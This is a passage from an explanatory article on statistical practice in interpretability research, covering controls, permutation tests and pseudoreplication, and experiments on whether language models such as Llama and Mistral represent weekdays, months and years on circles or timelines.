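| Ranks | 57% | 1.71 | 1 of 360 | 0.003 |

After the division, the average over all orders is 1, but the maximum still depends on the number of members. It is 3 for seven members and 1.5 for four, so dividing does not make weekdays comparable with card suits.

The p-value is exact because the analysis tries all 360 cyclic orders. It can't be zero because the stated order is one of them. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives an example with 1,000 random permutations for each of 30,000 genes. If researchers didn't count the observed arrangement, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them.

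Another reason to fix the layer in advance is that the smallest possible p-value for seven members is 1/360. A Bonferroni correction for more than 18 tests requires a smaller value, so if researchers test the weekdays at 32 layers and apply this correction, no result can be significant.

An exact p-value is also a poor measure of the size of an effect. Seven nearly equidistant points with a very faint ring could have a share of 35% and still get a p-value of 1/360, because every other order would score slightly lower. The ranks get the same p-value as the weekdays, although their order has two ends. The made-up strip with decaying inner products would get it too, since no other order gives the strip a higher share.

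Researchers should therefore compare the shares themselves. The weekdays are 25 points above the languages and 5 points above the ranks. To see how much these differences depend on the choice of sentences, researchers can resample the templates with replacement a thousand times and recalculate all three shares each time. Suppose 95% of the resampled differences lie between 17 and 33 points for the languages, and between −4 and 14 points for the ranks. The weekdays then follow their stated order much more closely than the languages do. But the comparison gives no good evidence that the order closes, because the ranks, an open category, score almost as high. The closure ratio would have been a better statistic for that claim.

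Comparing p-values with a threshold can also make similar results look different. If the weekdays had a share of 47% and a p-value of 0.047, and the languages had 46% and 0.056, only the weekdays would pass at the 5% level, although the shares differ by just one percentage point. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the mistake of concluding from such a pair of results that the two effects differ.

### Seven weekdays, however many prompts

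Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web page excerpts that end in a weekday. That many excerpts can locate the seven weekday centroids very precisely, but they still cover only seven members of one category.

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example with ten measurements from each of two rats, drawn from a population whose true mean is 50. Treating all 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027 for the hypothesis that the mean is 50, which would lead a researcher to wrongly reject that hypothesis. Averaging each rat's measurements first gives a p-value of 0.287. Taking more measurements from the same two rats would provide more information about those rats but not about others in the population.

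*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the observational unit, which is what researchers measure, from the experimental unit, which determines the sample size. In studies of weekdays, researchers measure prompts, but the right sample size depends on the claim. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) make this point about brain scans in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*. An experiment with "chair", "house" and "tree" may support a claim about those three words but not about nouns in general. In most of the datasets they reanalysed, ignoring the variation between stimuli had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200%.

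Stimuli don't need to be treated as a sample when they include every member of the population of interest, as the weekdays do. A claim that a particular model places the weekdays in calendar order has to generalise to new sentences, but not to new days. The sample size for that claim should be the number of templates rather than prompts, because prompts with the same template are not independent. But the claim that models arrange cyclic categories in rings and unordered ones in simplices has to generalise to new categories, and weekdays and languages provide only one category of each kind.

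A rough calculation shows how little extra prompts help. Let $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviation of the share between categories of the same kind, and $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation due to a single prompt. With $K$ categories and $m$ prompts each, the variance of the average share is about

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{Km}.$$

If $\sigma_c$ were 8 points and $\sigma_p$ were 50, one category with 100 prompts would give a standard error of 9.4 points. Raising the number of prompts to 10,000 would lower it only to 8.0, while using nine categories with 100 prompts each would lower it to 3.1. Likewise, a result from three models has a sample size of three, however many layers each model has.

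### The four possible outcomes

In the table below, "positive" means that a category meets the criterion set in advance. The control is an unordered category.

| Weekdays | Control | What the result permits |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | The biases that the control shares probably don't explain the weekday result, if the control would have revealed them |
| Positive | Positive | The weekday result alone is not evidence of an order, though a clearly larger effect for the weekdays may be |
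| Negative | Negative | There is no evidence of a weekday order, and the test may be too weak to find one |
| Negative | Positive | Something is probably wrong with the control or the analysis, and the weekday result needs checking too |

With an open control, a positive result means only that the weekdays' score doesn't establish a closed cycle.

Gupta and colleagues got the second outcome when "very rainy" shifted the weekday activations about as much as phrases about the time of day did. They said it was unclear whether the shifts had anything to do with time, and ran a different experiment to find out.

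### When the control itself misleads

A control category can give a positive result because its items have an order that nobody noticed. If the researchers discover this only after seeing the result, they should report the control anyway and explain the problem. Dropping controls that form rings would leave only those that support the claim.

The analysis may also produce rings from any data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to human emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT language model with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with whether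 the review was positive, at the uncorrected 5% level.

A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. The harder cases, according to the paper, are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. The paper also lists randomly rotating the activations as an easy check, but this is no use for the ring measurements described earlier, because rotation leaves every distance between centroids unchanged.

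Chance is a third explanation for a positive result on a control. With three independent unordered controls and a 5% threshold, the probability that at least one will be positive by chance is 14%. With ten, it is 40%.

Negative results can mislead too. Bots and colleagues give three reasons why a control may miss a bias: it has too little statistical power, two biases cancel out, or it doesn't share enough of the biases in the main test. All three could apply to the languages. Rarer names might have noisier centroids. Alphabetical lists could pull the languages towards the stated order, while the similarity of French and Spanish, three steps apart in that order, pulls against it. People also recite languages less often than they recite the days of the week.

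### Showing that the test can find a ring

A negative result is convincing only if the same test detects a ring when there is one. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from growing a protective film. Some samples receive an antibiotic known to prevent the film completely. If the film grew in those samples too, researchers could not trust the finding that a new compound had failed.

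For rings, the simplest positive control is to plant one. Take the activations for an unordered set of seven words and two new directions, $u$ and $v$, at right angles to each other and to all the differences between centroids. Then add

$$r\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7}\,u+\sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\,v\right)$$

to every activation of member $k$. If the original share was one third and the planted ring makes up a fraction $s$ of the new variance among the centroids, then

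$$F=s+\frac{1-s}{3}.$$

A ring with a quarter of the variance raises the share to 50%. Reaching the 62% in the worked example would require a ring with 43% of the variance. Researchers can plant weaker and weaker rings to find the weakest one that the test still detects in, say, 80% of attempts. If that ring has 40% of the variance, a negative result for the weekdays does not rule out a weaker ring.

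Jia (2026) used planted signals to check a method for predicting brain activity from language models in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*. The method reached 80% detection at a signal strength of 1.49, with 100 simulations at each strength. Jia warns that 1.49 is on the simulation's own scale, so it doesn't show how strong a real effect must be to be detected. Planting rings in real activations and measuring their strength as a share of the variance largely avoids this problem.

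A planted ring tests the statistics but not whether the researchers read the right layer and token. A small network trained on modular addition can test more of the procedure because it forms circles by itself, as in the experiment by Prieto and colleagues. The circle may not follow the counting order, though. A network that adds numbers modulo 7 could use waves that go around twice as the numbers run from 0 to 6. Its ring would then have the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and the first-harmonic share for the counting order would be zero. Someone who tested only the counting order would wrongly conclude that the method can't find rings. Such a network may also have a much clearer ring than a language model, so finding it doesn't show that the method can detect a faint one.

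### Using controls that don't match perfectly

No real category matches the weekdays in everything except the cycle, and Bots and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't verify whether a control shares the biases of the main test. But several imperfect controls can still indicate how large the bias would have to be to explain the result of the main test.

The worked example could also include seven place names, with an invented share of 42%. The languages would then be about 4 percentage points above the one third expected without any order, the place names about 9 and the weekdays about 29. Bias alone could explain the weekday result only if it were more than three times as large for weekdays as for either control. The two controls have different flaws, so a single flaw is unlikely to distort both in the same way. But if reciting a set in a fixed order affects the bias, the bias for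 weekdays could be well outside the range of the two controls.

A stricter approach is to compare the result with the strongest control rather than the average. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) does this for models of gene activity. It takes the 95th percentile for each of several kinds of randomised data and uses the highest as its threshold. Many patterns that looked convincing against weak controls disappeared against stronger ones. Similarly, Jia found that language-model features improved on a simple baseline in 5,819 of 11,232 comparisons, but against the strongest available control, the average difference across participants was negative in all three datasets.

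However, the strongest control scores highest partly by chance. If nine controls differ only by independent noise, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. Beating the strongest control is therefore a hard test, and a category that falls just short of it may still have a real order.

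## What shows that a circular representation is about time?

Even if the weekdays outscore every unordered and open control, they could form a ring for reasons unrelated to time. These controls can show that a model represents the seven names in a closed order, but not what the order stands for. There are at least three possibilities.

The ring might be a memorised list. A model could learn the weekdays the way people learn *do, re, mi, fa, so, la, ti*, as a sequence that starts again after the seventh item. The ring might instead reflect word association, with each name's position depending on the words that appear near it in text. Or position on the ring might represent time, so that it depends on when something happens, regardless of how a text describes it.

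All three readings predict the same ring for the names themselves, so telling them apart requires inputs that are not on the list.

| New input | Memorised list | Word association | Quantity of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | With June | With June, and nearer to July if texts often mention the two together | At the end of June, next to 1 July |
| Christmas Day 2023 and Christmas Day 2024 | No position among the weekdays | The same position, unless texts name the weekday | Monday and Wednesday |
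| 11 pm on Monday | At Monday | Pulled towards days that texts link with late nights, such as Friday and Saturday | Nearly halfway to Tuesday |
| "The hottest month in Sydney" | No position | Near July, if most texts describe northern summers | Near January |

The readings also need different comparison categories. If the sol-fa syllables form a ring like that of the weekdays, reciting a list is enough to produce one. Chords and hues test word association in the same way. The best comparison for the time reading is the compass, because a bearing also wraps around. If "slightly east of north" moved "north" as far around its ring as "late on Monday" moves "Monday", the model would be tracking positions in cycles generally, and not time in particular.

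An ordered list of names alone probably doesn't explain the circular representation of months. Seasonal words such as "ski" have no position in that list, yet they can reproduce the circle in word embeddings even after the month names lose their links to one another. But this result could reflect associations between words rather than a representation of time. The two explanations may be compatible, since a model could build a representation of time from associations.

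### Early and late on Monday

Engels and colleagues projected activations from layer 30 of Mistral 7B, near the end of the model, onto a plane fitted to the weekdays. "Very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

A representation of time would behave this way, but the only evidence is plots. The team did not measure the size of the shifts or try phrases unrelated to time, so it is unclear whether "very wet on Monday" would have moved the activations as far.

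Gupta and colleagues ran the experiment with both additions in Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts had the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days. They read the activation at the weekday, which comes after the time and so can reflect it.

The model did represent the hour, but almost entirely outside the ring. The first principal component held 19.5% of the variance, and 99% of the variation along it was between hours. The second and third held 13.5% and 11.5% and mainly separated the weekdays. The evidence for separate representations is how cleanly the hours and days fell on different components, not the angle between the components, since principal components are always at right angles. Only 0.2% of the variation among the mean activations for the hours lay in the weekday plane. A random plane in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would hold 2/4096 of it on average, or 0.05%,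 so the overlap is small but probably not zero.

Within the plane, early hours rotated the activations towards the previous day and late hours rotated them towards the next, as in Mistral. The rotation was at most 6.3 degrees, about an eighth of the angle between neighbouring days.

Phrases about weather and mood shifted the activations about as far as clock hours did, so the size of the shift is not evidence that the representation is about time. This doesn't explain why the shifts for clock hours run in the right direction, but word association might. News reports often mention late Monday and early Tuesday together, which could draw the two phrases slightly closer even if the model doesn't represent the time of day. Nobody has tested this explanation. Counting how often such phrases occur together would be a simple check.

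### Trying to move the clock

A small shift could still matter if the model used it. Gupta and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and altered the activation at "Wednesday" to test whether moving it towards Thursday would make the model predict a later departure time.

They began with 32 sentence openings and dropped those for which the model already strongly favoured one hour, since a fixed answer would leave little room for change. Twelve openings remained, which made 84 prompts with the seven days. The team then added up the probabilities of 625 written times, such as "7pm" and "19:00", to get a probability $p_h$ for each hour $h$. Ordinary averages fail here because the mean of 23:00 and 01:00 would be noon, so the team used a circular mean. It treats the hours as points on a clock face and takes the direction of their weighted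 sum:

$$\hat h=\frac{24}{2\pi}\,\arg\sum_{h=0}^{23}p_h\,e^{2\pi i h/24}.$$

Moving the activation along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. If the ring worked like a clock hand, moving halfway to the next day would change the predicted hour by 12 hours.

This negative result is convincing because the experiment included a positive control. The team took the average difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part that ran along the ring, and pushed the activation the same distance as before in the remaining direction. The predicted hour moved by −1.8 hours when they pushed towards "early" and by +1.1 hours when they pushed towards "late". A random push of equal size changed it by less than 0.03 hours. So a change of this size at the weekday does affect the model's prediction if it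 is in the right direction, which is off the ring.

### The space between the days

The remaining experiments in the study tested whether the arcs between weekdays represent anything. One of them relied on earlier findings that a model's activations in normal use tend to lie in stable regions, where small changes have little effect on later layers. Unnatural activations tend to be more sensitive to such changes.

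Gupta and colleagues drew a smooth closed curve $\sigma(u)$ through the seven centroids. To move a prompt about day $s$ to position $u$ on the curve, they replaced its activation $a$ with

$$x=a+\sigma(u)-c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is the centroid of day $s$. They made this change at layer 2 and measured how strongly layer 28 responded to a further small change in $x$. The measure was the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each number in the later activation changes with each number in the earlier one. They repeated it at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre.

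The models' sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. These low regions extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between weekdays than at them.

| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes towards or away from the centre | Random changes outside the centroids' space | All directions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
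| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The pattern is strong for changes along the ring in the two larger models, but modest overall. In GPT-2 XL, it is nearly absent except along the ring. The pattern may arise because the model's output vocabulary has seven weekday names and nothing between them. When the team removed the weekday names from the output in Llama, the pattern became much weaker but did not disappear.

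Steering also changed the model's output in steps. The output changed little near a weekday and rapidly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change, which fits the smooth results Wurgaft and colleagues obtained at a late layer. Few layers remain after layer 28 to turn a small difference into a step.

The arcs might have represented uncertainty instead of time of day. To test this, the team wrote 6,720 sentences that favoured one of two days to varying degrees, from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through an even split to the reverse. If half of the activations point towards Monday and half towards Wednesday, their mean points towards Tuesday, although no single activation does. The team therefore examined the two groups separately instead of averaging them.

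When the sentence was evenly split between two days, the activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when it was certain, but no further from the nearest weekday's spoke. For days two apart, the typical offset was 0.22 of a day's spacing in one condition and 0.19 in the other, a negligible difference. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern. The exception was neighbouring days, whose spokes are too close together for the groups to separate cleanly.

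Ordinary web text did not fill the arcs either, since the words before a weekday mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating the ring. One published excerpt gives office hours of 9 am to 5 pm just before the weekday. But the excerpts were not a sample of sentences about time, so they are weaker evidence about clocks than the prompts with explicit hours.

Gupta and colleagues note that a different curve through the centroids might pass through less sensitive regions, and that researchers don't yet know what causes the stable regions or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. They add that because weekdays have only seven values, they may be more likely than, say, colours to have discrete representations. The time-of-day and uncertainty results come only from Llama, whereas the original finding came from Mistral.

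The study makes a continuous clock unlikely, but seven discrete states could still represent time, as the separate boxes on a paper calendar do. Every prompt in the study names a weekday, so none tests whether the position for "Wednesday" stands for the day or only for the word.

Dates would test this more directly. A researcher could fit the plane to weekday names, then project activations for "25 December 2024" and check whether they land at the position for Wednesday. Obscure dates would be best, because texts often state the weekday of a famous one. The model would also have to name the right weekday when asked. If it can't, activations that land in the wrong position show only that the model can't match the date to its weekday.

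### Probes for dates in history

Research on open time has already moved beyond short lists of names. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict dates from the activations of Llama-2 models. They used 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. None of the figures' names contains a year, so the probe can't get the year of death from digits in the name.

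They scored the probes on items held out from training, using $R^2$, the share of the variance in the dates that the predictions explain.

| Model | Historical figures | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Probes with a hidden layer did little better, which suggests that the dates lie roughly along a line in the activations.

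Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the objection that a model might only have a separate feature for each group, such as each country or century, and that the probe could supply the layout by giving each feature the right number. They therefore trained probes without any historical figures from one century and tested them on that century. They measured error as the fraction of all items that the probe placed closer to the correct date than the item being tested, so random guessing would give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error was 0.115 when the century was in the probe's training data and 0.119 when it was not.

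That is a good result, but most held-out centuries have training data on both sides. A seventeenth-century figure probably shares vocabulary with figures from the sixteenth and eighteenth, so a probe could place it between them by association. Gurnee and Tegmark also acknowledge that features for groups with different boundaries from the ones they chose could explain some of the generalisation.

They also intervened on a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the model prompts about a famous song, film and book that ended in "was written in 19", then fixed the neuron at different values. The predicted decade changed in all three cases, so the neuron affects dates in these prompts, but it might only make some digits more likely than others. Running the same intervention on a price that begins with "19" would help to rule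 that out.

### The same dates from static word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probing experiment on the same historical figures with static word embeddings, which ignore context. He represented each name by the average of its word vectors and trained the same kind of linear probe to predict the year of death. $R^2$ ranged from 0.42 to 0.57 across embeddings. GloVe, a widely used embedding, scored 0.50, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.78 on the same people.

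Part of this gap comes from knowing who a name refers to. Averaging the vectors for "Carl" and "Sagan" mixes in everyone else called Carl. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles, which an algorithm learns from the words around links to each article and from the articles it is linked with. With these vectors, which were available for only 63% of the figures, $R^2$ rose to 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same people. The comparison somewhat favours the static vectors, because each already belongs to an identified person and the datasets also came from Wikipedia. Even so, the result shows that fixed associations can support nearly all of the probe's accuracy.

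Barenholtz also argues that the models mostly sort people into the right century, whereas a timeline should order them within it. Within centuries, the correlation between predicted and actual years was at most 0.12. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a noisy timeline would give similar values. Nearly all of the variance in the years of death, 99.6%, is between centuries. Let $w=0.004$ be the share within them, and suppose that the probe's errors are equally large everywhere and ignore century boundaries. If the total variance is $V$, a well-calibrated linear probe shrinks real differences in date by the factor $R^2$ and adds noise with variance $R^2(1-R^2)V$. The expected correlation within centuries is then

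$$r=\sqrt{\frac{R^2w}{R^2w+1-R^2}}.$$

| Representation | $R^2$ | Expected correlation for a noisy timeline | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GloVe word vectors | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The measured values are what one would expect if centuries played no special role. They don't prove that the models have a timeline, since other kinds of error could give the same numbers, but they are no evidence against one. Another of Barenholtz's tests is no evidence against a timeline either. Removing everything in the activations that century membership could predict reduced $R^2$ to almost zero, but the same would happen with a perfect timeline, because only 0.4% of the variance is left to predict.

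The language models do somewhat better than the static vectors on a harder test. Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out each period in turn. Across all the held-out predictions, $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B. It was negative for the static vectors, including those for Wikipedia articles, so their predictions were worse than guessing the average year every time. The models' scores are low, but they suggest that something in the activations generalizes to unfamiliar periods better than the fixed associations in the static vectors do.

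How much credit a model deserves therefore depends on the baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe's score between a floor, which simple inputs can reach, and a ceiling, which the full input allows:

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{model}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

If we assume that a name determines its owner's year of death, the maximum score is 1. With GloVe as the baseline, Llama-2-7B achieves $(0.78-0.50)/(1-0.50)$, or 56%, of the possible improvement. With the Wikipedia vectors as the baseline, it achieves only $(0.82-0.80)/(1-0.80)$, or 10%. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies using only the input text as the baseline, and found that some of their claims held up while the text largely explained others.

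### Years seen from the present

Comparing years with ordinary numbers avoids some of these problems, because the digits stay the same. In *The Other Mind* (AAAI 2026), Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. As a control, they replaced "year" in the prompt with "number".

They compared the ratings with several formulas. For plain numbers on a logarithmic scale, the distance between $i$ and $j$ is $|\log i-\log j|$. For years seen from 2025, they used each year's distance from that date. If both years are on the same side of it, the formula is

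$$d=\big|\log|2025-i|-\log|2025-j|\big|,$$

and for years on opposite sides, the two logarithms are added instead. The predictions are very different. On the plain scale, 2005 and 2015 are 0.005 apart and 1525 and 1535 are 0.007 apart. Seen from 2025, the recent pair is 0.69 apart and the older pair only 0.02.

The plain scale fitted most models best when the prompt said "number". When it said "year", the scale centred on 2025 fitted best in most models. The digits can't explain this change, so the models must treat years differently from other numbers. The choice of 2025 is less certain, because the team fixed it in advance after finding that letting it vary generally gave results they could not interpret. A separate estimate put the reference point between 2010 and 2024 in the five models where it was relatively clear.

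Li and colleagues also looked for neurons that responded more strongly to digits after "Year:" than to the same digits after "Number:". In several models, especially larger ones, the average activation of these neurons was lowest near a particular year and rose towards both the past and the future. They did not select neurons by the shape of this curve, so the selection could not have created the low point.

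Their layer-by-layer probes are harder to interpret because they read the activations just before the model gave its similarity rating. In late layers, a probe may therefore detect only the upcoming rating.

Word association could still explain why years seem to be arranged around the present. Texts describe many distinct events for recent years but very little for 2400 or 2410, so a model has little basis for distinguishing those two years. Li and colleagues found dense clusters of distant years in three text-embedding models and suggest that the pattern comes from the training text. Those models are neural networks that process context, so they can't show whether static word vectors would produce the same pattern. The clusters also fit the earlier finding that recent years are more spread out in GPT-2-small.

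### What a match with word vectors means

If static word vectors give the same result as a language model, the result is not evidence that the model does more than word association. The model could still represent time, because the static vectors for the months already form a ring in calendar order, and a model could use that ring as a calendar.

Nor is it enough for a model to do better than static vectors, as the phrase "very late on Monday" shows. Averaging its word vectors adds the same vector $s$ for "very", "late" and "on", whichever day follows. On a regular ring, the direction from day $k$ towards the next is $t_k=(-\sin\theta_k,\cos\theta_k)$. These seven directions point evenly around the circle, so

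$$\sum_k s\cdot t_k=s\cdot\sum_k t_k=0.$$

When $s$ is small compared with the ring, some days move forward and others move back, and the average turn is close to zero. Averaged word vectors therefore can't move each day towards the next. Llama's activations did turn on average, which requires the model to combine the phrase with the day. But the phrases about weather and mood turned them about as much, so the model's ability to combine the two isn't specific to time.

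Barenholtz recommends tests in which the words suggest a different date from the correct one. A 2015 obituary headline for a film star of the 1950s contains words associated with the 1950s, so a probe that relies on association should date it too early. For weekdays, a sentence could say that the Monday meeting took place a day late. The sentence names only Monday, but a model that keeps track of time should represent Tuesday in its activations by the end of it.

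## Does the model compute with the circle?

A probe can recover dates from an untrained language model. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) fitted a probe to Pythia-1.4B as it was before training, and the probe explained 96% of the variance in the day of the year. An untrained network already represents different words differently, which is enough for a probe. To find out whether a model uses a circle, researchers have to change the circle while the model runs and check whether its answer changes.

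### What a probe reads and what the model reads

Suppose an activation holds two noisy copies of a quantity $s$:

$$x_1=s+\epsilon_1,\qquad x_2=s+\epsilon_2,$$

where the errors are independent and have variances 0.01 and 0.1. The best linear probe gives the cleaner copy ten times as much weight, so its direction lies within 6 degrees of the $x_1$ axis. If later layers read only $x_2$, removing the probe's direction from the activation still leaves them 89% of the signal.

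In general, the best probe direction is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}c$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $c$ is their covariance with the property being probed, both estimated from the data. The directions that affect the answer depend on the weights of the later layers, and Fadnavis and colleagues argue that there is no general reason for the probe direction to match them.

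One study tested whether Gemma 2 2B computes with the circle by asking it questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" Removing the probe's directions at layer 1 lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The study also used distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions by their effect on the model's output. Removing four of these directions lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%, while removing four random ones had almost no effect. Single-digit addition gave a similar result. Removing a perfect probe's directions had no effect on accuracy, but removing those found by distributed alignment search lowered it by 68 percentage points.

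The angle between the probe's directions and the trained directions was about 88 degrees. For random subspaces with $k$ dimensions each, in a space of $d$ dimensions, the typical angle is

$$\arccos\sqrt{k/d},$$

which is 88.3 degrees for $k=2$ and $d=2304$. The probe was therefore no closer to the causal directions than chance. The angle is weak evidence by itself, though, because almost any two small subspaces in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. As the team acknowledges, a direction at right angles to the trained ones could still affect the answer by another route. The removals are the stronger evidence.

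Removal tests also have limits. The search favours directions whose removal does the most damage, and these need not encode dates. At layer 1, the associated sparse-autoencoder features responded to forms of the verb "to be", so the search may have found part of how the model processes the question. A removal that doesn't hurt performance is also ambiguous. Seven weekday centroids can span six dimensions, so removing the plane of the ring may leave four in which the days still differ. Such a result would show that the model can do the task without the ring, but the model might still use the ring when it is there.

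### Replacing Monday with Thursday

Engels and colleagues tested the reverse, whether the ring alone is enough. Their prompts had the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with 49 questions about weekdays and 144 about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Neither model could do the same arithmetic when the prompt stated it as a plain sum modulo 7 or 12.

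The team turned Monday into Thursday using the circular probe described earlier, which maps five principal components to calendar positions on a circle. They moved the activation at "Monday" to Thursday's position and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts, so that only the position on the circle distinguished one day from another at that word. They then measured the difference in logits, or log odds, between the correct answers for Monday and Thursday.

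They compared this edit with three others: replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, replacing only the five principal components, and replacing the whole activation with the average. In early layers, editing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with the one from the new day's prompt. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle at layer 5 of Mistral, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

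The circular edit usually worked better than replacing all five components, even though those components contain the circle. The five-component edit left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any traces of the original day, so the circular edit's advantage may come from averaging out those traces.

Another result makes it less likely that the probe created the circle. At layer 8 of Mistral, the probe gave an average logit difference of −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. A plane from the team's sparse-autoencoder search, which had no calendar labels, gave −2.01, or about 7 to 1. This plane also worked at layer 6, with a difference of −2.32. The probe fitted at layer 8 gave a difference of 0.03 at layer 6, so on average the model favoured neither the original answer nor the new one.

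None of the three comparisons used a plane that shows the days in the wrong order. Such a plane could also change the answer. If the days form a regular simplex, some plane shows them as a heptagon in any order, and Thursday's corner in that plane is still closer to Thursday's centroid than to any other. Suppose later layers score each day by the inner product of the activation with that day's centroid. The average effect of the edit, relative to replacing the whole activation, is then

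$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}|P(x_i-x_j)|^2}{\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|^2},$$

where $x_i$ are the centroids and $P$ projects them onto the plane. This ratio is the plane's share of the variance, which is one third for a simplex of seven members.

The circular edit did much better than a third, which suggests that the calendar plane is special. However, later layers don't respond in proportion to a change. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation around the ring, the output changed in steps. A weak push towards Thursday might therefore have nearly the full effect, so a test with the days in scrambled order would still be worthwhile.

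### Six plus August

Even if a model reads the month from a circle, it may not use the circle for arithmetic. To find the month six months after August, it could rotate August halfway around a circle of twelve months, or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues looked for evidence to distinguish these methods in Llama-3.1-8B, which correctly answered 82% of their questions about months for intervals of up to a year.

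One experiment used a form of distributed alignment search that trains directions in the model's activations so that swapping their contents between prompts produces a particular answer. For example, moving "October" from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". At the last token, swapping the starting month worked nearly every time just before the multi-layer perceptron of layer 18. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer began to work nearly every time. The model therefore seems to combine the month and the interval in that perceptron.

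Probes found a circle of months at the month's own token throughout the model, but they couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The circle was therefore not where it would have to be if the model computed the answer by rotation.

The best evidence for addition comes from swaps between questions about months and ordinary sums. When the team moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. They also moved the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model never answered with a month, and in more than 60% of these tests it gave the number that addition predicts, here 14, or that number plus 100.

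Two questions whose answer was March could produce different sums, 3 and 15. Both sums would be at the same position on a circle of twelve months, so rotation around the circle would not preserve the difference. The model's mistakes also suggest that it adds. Most occurred when the answer passed the end of the year, and even when the model answered a question such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly, swaps often recovered the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. Converting the sum to a month is a separate step that can fail after the addition succeeds.

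The model does use circles to add, but their periods suit decimal numbers. On a circle with period $T$, the sum $n$ is at angle $2\pi n/T$. A period of 10 puts 14 at the same position as 4, whereas a calendar circle, with a period of 12, would put it with 2. The team found features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, which would explain the extra hundred.

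To test whether the model uses these features, the team fitted probes for them on ordinary addition alone, then used the probes to alter the activations for questions about months. The answers changed to the months that the new sums predicted. This is good evidence because the probes were fitted without any data about months, but the intervention required circles with ten times their normal radius, so the features may not control the answer by themselves.

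The team traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 perceptron. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. When the team instead set only the other neurons in that perceptron to zero, accuracy was still 86%.

These findings are consistent with Engels and colleagues' experiment but narrow their claim. Engels and colleagues changed the word "Monday" in early layers, before the model had combined it with the interval. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the model does the addition. Llama-3.1-8B may read the month from a circle, convert it to a number, add the interval, and convert the sum back to a month. If so, the calendar circle is an input to the calculation, and the stronger claim that it is the fundamental unit of computation is false for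 this model.

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama, so Mistral 7B might still rotate its circle. They also tested only forward intervals and did not trace how Llama converts 14 to February, a step that could involve a calendar circle.

### Steering along the curve

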